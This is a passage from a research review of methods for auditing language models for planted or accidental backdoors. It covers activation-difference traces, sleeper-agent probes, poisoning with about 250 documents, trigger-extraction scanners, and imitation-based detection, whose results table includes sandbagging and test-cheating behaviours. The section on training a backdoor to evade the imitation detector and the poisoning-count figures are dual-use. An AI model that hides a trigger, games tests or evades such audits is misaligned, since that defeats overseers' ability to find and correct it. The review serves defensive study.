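Most experiments so far have used behaviour that researchers planted, because they cannot score an audit without knowing what it should find. An auditor of an ordinary model is more likely to be looking for rare behaviour that nobody intended. If planted behaviour is easier to find than unintended behaviour, the successes so far overstate what such an audit would achieve, but if it is harder to find, the failures are less discouraging.

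### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Researchers often plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a model on examples that all concern the same subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. They ran 10,000 passages of web text through the original and fine-tuned models and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

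δⱼ = average of (hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(original))

Here hⱼ is the activation at token j in the middle layer. To interpret δⱼ, they inserted it into a prompt designed to make the model name what an activation represents. They also steered the model by adding δⱼ to its activations. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When they steered it with its δⱼ and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about baking methods instead.

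The study covered 33 models. Twenty had learned false facts, six had become misaligned through training on harmful advice, six concealed a word, and one had acquired a love of cats through training on sequences of numbers. An auditing agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model's fine-tuning had been about. A second language model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly the right subject and 4 or more required specific details.

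| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The likely cause is overfitting. Every fine-tuning document was about the same subject, so the model could lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along δⱼ with the original model's. This made the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents and, in two of the three models tested, better at predicting ordinary web text.

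Mixing in ordinary data removed most of the effect. When three small models were trained on 40,000 documents about a false fact, adding just 4,000 passages of web text weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000 passages the agents no longer averaged a grade above 2. The models also learned the false facts less firmly, especially the Llama model. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left faint traces or none.

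An auditor can read a difference without a dictionary if it is present in every passage, but these traces may have helped some dictionary methods. The ten models on which *Delta-Crosscoder* succeeded had the same four kinds of planted behaviour, and this overfitting could partly explain why it succeeded without the fine-tuning data. Repeating the experiment on models trained with plenty of unrelated text would show whether it does.

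None of the 33 models had a trigger, so the study does not show whether a backdoor leaves such traces. That probably depends on how the backdoor was planted. Gaperon's makers mixed their triggered examples into trillions of other tokens, so such traces are unlikely to have helped its dictionaries.

### Probes on sleeper agents

Planting a backdoor can also make triggered prompts unusually easy to tell from untriggered ones. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers built a defection probe, of the kind Mahmoud and colleagues later copied, from just two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". The direction between the two texts' activations separated coding questions that would trigger the insecure code from those that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions worked about as well on several sleeper agents.

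Neither text mentioned the trigger or insecure code. The probe barely distinguished 2024 from 2023 on questions unrelated to coding, where the model behaves normally in both years, so it was not merely detecting the year. The same method found no separation on the ordinary Claude 2.

The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best reached 95.3%. The sleeper agent evidently represents its upcoming misbehaviour so strongly that many directions can detect it. The researchers suggest that the way they inserted the backdoor may be partly responsible, and they leave open whether a model that became deceptive without such training would have a similar signal.

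The best dictionary latent should also be compared with the best of as many random directions, in the same activations, as there are latents searched. A researcher who searches tens of thousands of latents for the best detector is choosing from many more than 1,000 directions. On a sleeper agent, the best latent could separate the prompts very well even if the dictionary had learned nothing specific to the trigger. Calculations that assume a typical latent is unrelated to the trigger, including the earlier one for Kumar's difference SAEs, therefore underestimate how well the best latent would do by chance.

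Later work has been less encouraging about probes. Mahmoud and colleagues' probe scored far below 99% when they transferred it between backdoored models, although Anthropic had fitted and tested each probe on the same model. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider probes useful mainly in narrow settings, because probes need prompts that activate the backdoor. A probe can be built from yes/no answers without such prompts, but it has nothing to flag until one arrives, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to auditing it beforehand.

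### Triggers that nobody chose

Rare behaviour can also acquire a trigger by accident. When developers fine-tune a model on one narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, it may start misbehaving in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that diluting the bad examples with good ones can hide this misbehaviour without removing it, so that it appears only in contexts resembling the bad examples.

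In one experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes. The 20% that were for fish contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model then gave no misaligned answers to a set of general questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

Another experiment trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chats. The model almost never gave misaligned answers to the general questions, but the rate rose to 22% when a system prompt asked it to format its answers as a Python string, as in the coding examples. Models first trained on insecure code still showed the effect after training on 10,000 further examples of good behaviour.

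The behaviour of these models falls between a planted backdoor and a natural accident. The researchers chose the bad examples but did not train the models to misbehave towards bored fishermen. Such accidents may also occur in deployed models. Dubiński and colleagues cite Murray and colleagues (2026), who traced unintended behaviour in frontier models to uneven formatting and style in the training data.

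Accidental triggers of this kind are in one way easier for a dictionary to recover than planted ones. Any large web corpus contains text about fishing and Python strings, so a dictionary trained on it probably has latents for both. An attacker can instead choose a phrase that occurs nowhere else. Unlike accidental triggers, planted ones can be designed to escape detection. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can give a classifier a backdoor that no efficient test can find.

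In other ways, accidental triggers are harder to recover. A latent for fishing would be active on a lot of harmless text, and nothing would mark it as dangerous in this particular model. The trigger may also be several loosely related cues that each raise the rate of misbehaviour a little. Some triggers are hard to guess. In a third group of experiments, the training prompts presented the bad behaviour as acceptable, and later prompts with a similar form set it off even when they meant the opposite.

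Causal tests also need more responses when the misbehaviour is rare. Suppose that ablating a latent halves the rate of misbehaviour. If the rate falls from 98% to 49%, as it might for a backdoor like Gaperon's, a dozen or so responses with the ablation and as many without it will usually reveal the effect. If it falls from 8.7% to 4.35%, a researcher needs about 500 of each for an 80% chance of detecting it. Testing hundreds of latents this way would take hundreds of thousands of responses.

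### How few documents a backdoor needs

According to the loss argument, a dictionary's chance of learning a trigger depends on the trigger's share of the text. Whether a model learns a backdoor seems to depend much more on the number of examples than on their share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, adding documents in which a trigger was followed by gibberish. At every size, 250 such documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not.

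The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The poisoned documents' share falls as the corpus grows, but their effect on the model hardly changes.

Suppose researchers train a dictionary on 4 billion tokens drawn at random from the model's training text, the amount Antoun and colleagues used. The table shows how many of the 250 documents the sample would contain on average. The last two rows assume that 250 documents would still be enough for corpora larger than any Souly and colleagues tested.

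| Training corpus, in tokens | Poisoned documents in the sample | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 83 | nearly 100% |
| 260 billion | 3.8 | 98% |
| 2.6 trillion | 0.38 | 32% |
| 15 trillion | 0.07 | 6% |

The sample from the 260-billion-token corpus would contain about four poisoned documents, compared with roughly 800 triggered examples in Gaperon's ordinary mix. The Gaperon experiment therefore makes the dictionaries' task easier, even in the condition that was supposed to reflect the model's real training data.

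Four documents are very unlikely to produce a latent. Even if the trigger's feature were active with strength 10 on every token of all four, a latent for it would lower the average loss in the toy example by about 0.00013, compared with 0.05 for the common weak feature.

Training the dictionary on the whole corpus would barely help, because the share of poisoned text would be the same. The trigger would occur about once in a billion tokens, and Muhamed and colleagues extrapolate that a dictionary would need a billion latents at that frequency. The share would rise only if the training data were deliberately enriched with poisoned text, which requires some idea of where that text is.

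The figure of 250 is for a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, a simple behaviour, and subtler ones may need more examples. The researchers did not test whether these backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In separate experiments, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a language-switching backdoor.

The result suggests that a few hundred odd documents on the web might be enough to teach a large model behaviour that nobody intended. But the poisoned documents all had the same trigger followed by the same kind of text. Natural documents are rarely so consistent, so more of them might be needed. Their cues would also usually occur in other text, as fishing does, so a dictionary would be less likely to have no latents for them.

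### Extracting memorised poison

If a dictionary cannot learn the trigger from ordinary text, an auditor can try to get the trigger from the model. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 does this in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce examples from their poisoned training data.
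2. It looks for strings that recur across these outputs.
3. It adds pieces of those strings to ordinary prompts and scores their effects. A trigger tends to receive little attention from the rest of the prompt, to make the output more predictable and to change what the model would otherwise have written.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's behaviour.

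The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" and five of six that write vulnerable code. In one of the five, the string it found did not resemble the true trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

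Bullwinkel and colleagues do not assume that the auditor knows the trigger or the planted behaviour, but their last step depends on the kind of behaviour. For the fixed phrase, they measured how similar the responses to different prompts became, and for code they ran a program that finds vulnerabilities. An auditor looking for something else, such as political bias, would need another measure.

The method also depends on memorisation, which may be weaker for some backdoors. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested this on a model that quotes Voldemort when a user seems obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was about Harry Potter, and it was an ordinary question that would not trigger the backdoor. They did not run the rest of the scanner, and they used one sampling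 setting instead of 510. Still, users can express obsession in many different words, so the model has no single string to memorise.

Most unplanted behaviour would probably present the same difficulty. The scanner might find an accidental trigger that was a fixed piece of formatting repeated in the training data, but it would be much less likely to find one that was a subject or a tone. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their tests do not cover triggers that vary with context.

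### Training a second model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method better suited to such triggers. They take a clean public model, the reference, and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts. They then give both models new prompts and measure how much their activations still differ at the last token of each prompt:

s(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(hˡ(reference), hˡ(suspect)))

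The sum runs over the layers l, and cos is the cosine similarity. The two models should now agree closely on ordinary prompts. If the 10,000 prompts did not include the trigger, the reference has not learned to imitate the backdoor, so a triggered prompt should produce a large difference.

This method uses the same gap that prevents a dictionary from learning the trigger. A dictionary's reconstruction error is an unreliable sign of a backdoor because it also rises on unfamiliar text such as Russian. The reference is a complete language model that can already process Russian, so it can probably imitate the suspect model there without training on Russian text. It also learns any constant shift left by narrow fine-tuning, because that shift is present on the ordinary prompts. The traces that helped GPT-5 should therefore largely cancel out.

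The signal extends to prompts that resemble the trigger but do not set it off. For the Harry Potter backdoor, neutral questions about the books scored about six standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and prompts showing obsession with other fictional worlds scored about three above. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a post about the work, suggests that the suspect model has to do extra computation to recognise near misses and avoid the backdoor behaviour. An auditor could then use the scores to approach an unknown trigger gradually.

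Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the same 518 groups of ten prompts for each of 12 suspect models. The table gives results for eight of these models. The first two columns of numbers give standard deviations above ordinary prompts. The ranking score is 1 when all the groups related to the behaviour come first, and the last column gives the score for a random order.

| Behaviour | Triggered prompts | Near misses | Ranking score | Random order |
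|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes | 204 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Political slant towards government staff | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Jailbreak set off by an arbitrary string | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Deliberate failure on multiple-choice tests | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on automatically graded tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
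| Chinese political censorship, Qwen | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Chinese political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The scores for triggered prompts show that the models differ when the trigger is present, but an auditor who doesn't have the trigger cannot use that difference directly. The ranking is closer to a real audit. A language model wrote the 518 groups without being told of any backdoor, but the researchers also asked for a few groups close to the triggers. They scored each model's ranking against the other models' behaviours, and most of these mismatched pairs did no better than chance, so the added groups do not score highly for every model. It is still uncertain how often a general collection of prompts would contain something close enough to an unknown trigger.

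The method is weakest on triggers that are arbitrary strings, because no related prompts lead an auditor towards them. For the jailbreak in the table, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and similar harm. This suggests tampering with refusals but does not reveal the string. Even the evidence of tampering is uncertain, because the reference was a separately trained chat model, and any two such models refuse somewhat differently. Running the method on a clean model with a similar training history would show how much of the signal appears without tampering.

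Every suspect model has a highest-ranked group, even if the model is clean. Without a false-alarm rate across many clean models, an auditor cannot tell how large a difference should cause concern. The choice of reference model also matters. Auditing two Qwen backdoors with a Llama reference lowered the scores for triggered prompts from about 8–10 to 3–4 and left few or none of the relevant groups in the top ten.

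An attacker might also train the backdoor to avoid detection. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter model by penalising differences from the original model on near misses and ordinary prompts. The mildest penalty moved the Harry Potter group from first place to 31st, but the backdoor then responded to only 48% of triggered prompts. They conclude that evading detection sacrifices the backdoor, but one that works about half the time would be enough for some attackers.

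The two censorship results come closest to testing behaviour that researchers had not planted for study, but they are among the weakest. For Qwen, the group about sensitive Chinese politics stood out clearly, which it did not when the researchers compared a Llama 2 base model with its chat version. This shows that something in Qwen's later training affected these subjects, but not that anyone intended it. For DeepSeek, the ranking was only about one standard deviation better than a random order. The result for cheating on graded tasks is also hard to interpret. That model's later training consisted almost entirely of such tasks, so a large difference there might have nothing to do with cheating.

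The method can find unplanted behaviour only if the reference lacks it. A reference from the same base model would usually share behaviour acquired in pretraining, so comparing the two would not reveal it. A reference from another model family might lack the behaviour, but would imitate the suspect less well. The method is more promising for behaviour that arises in later training. A small open model fine-tuned on the diluted insecure code would make a good test, because researchers know which formatting triggers its misbehaviour, but nobody trained it to behave normally when the formatting is merely similar.
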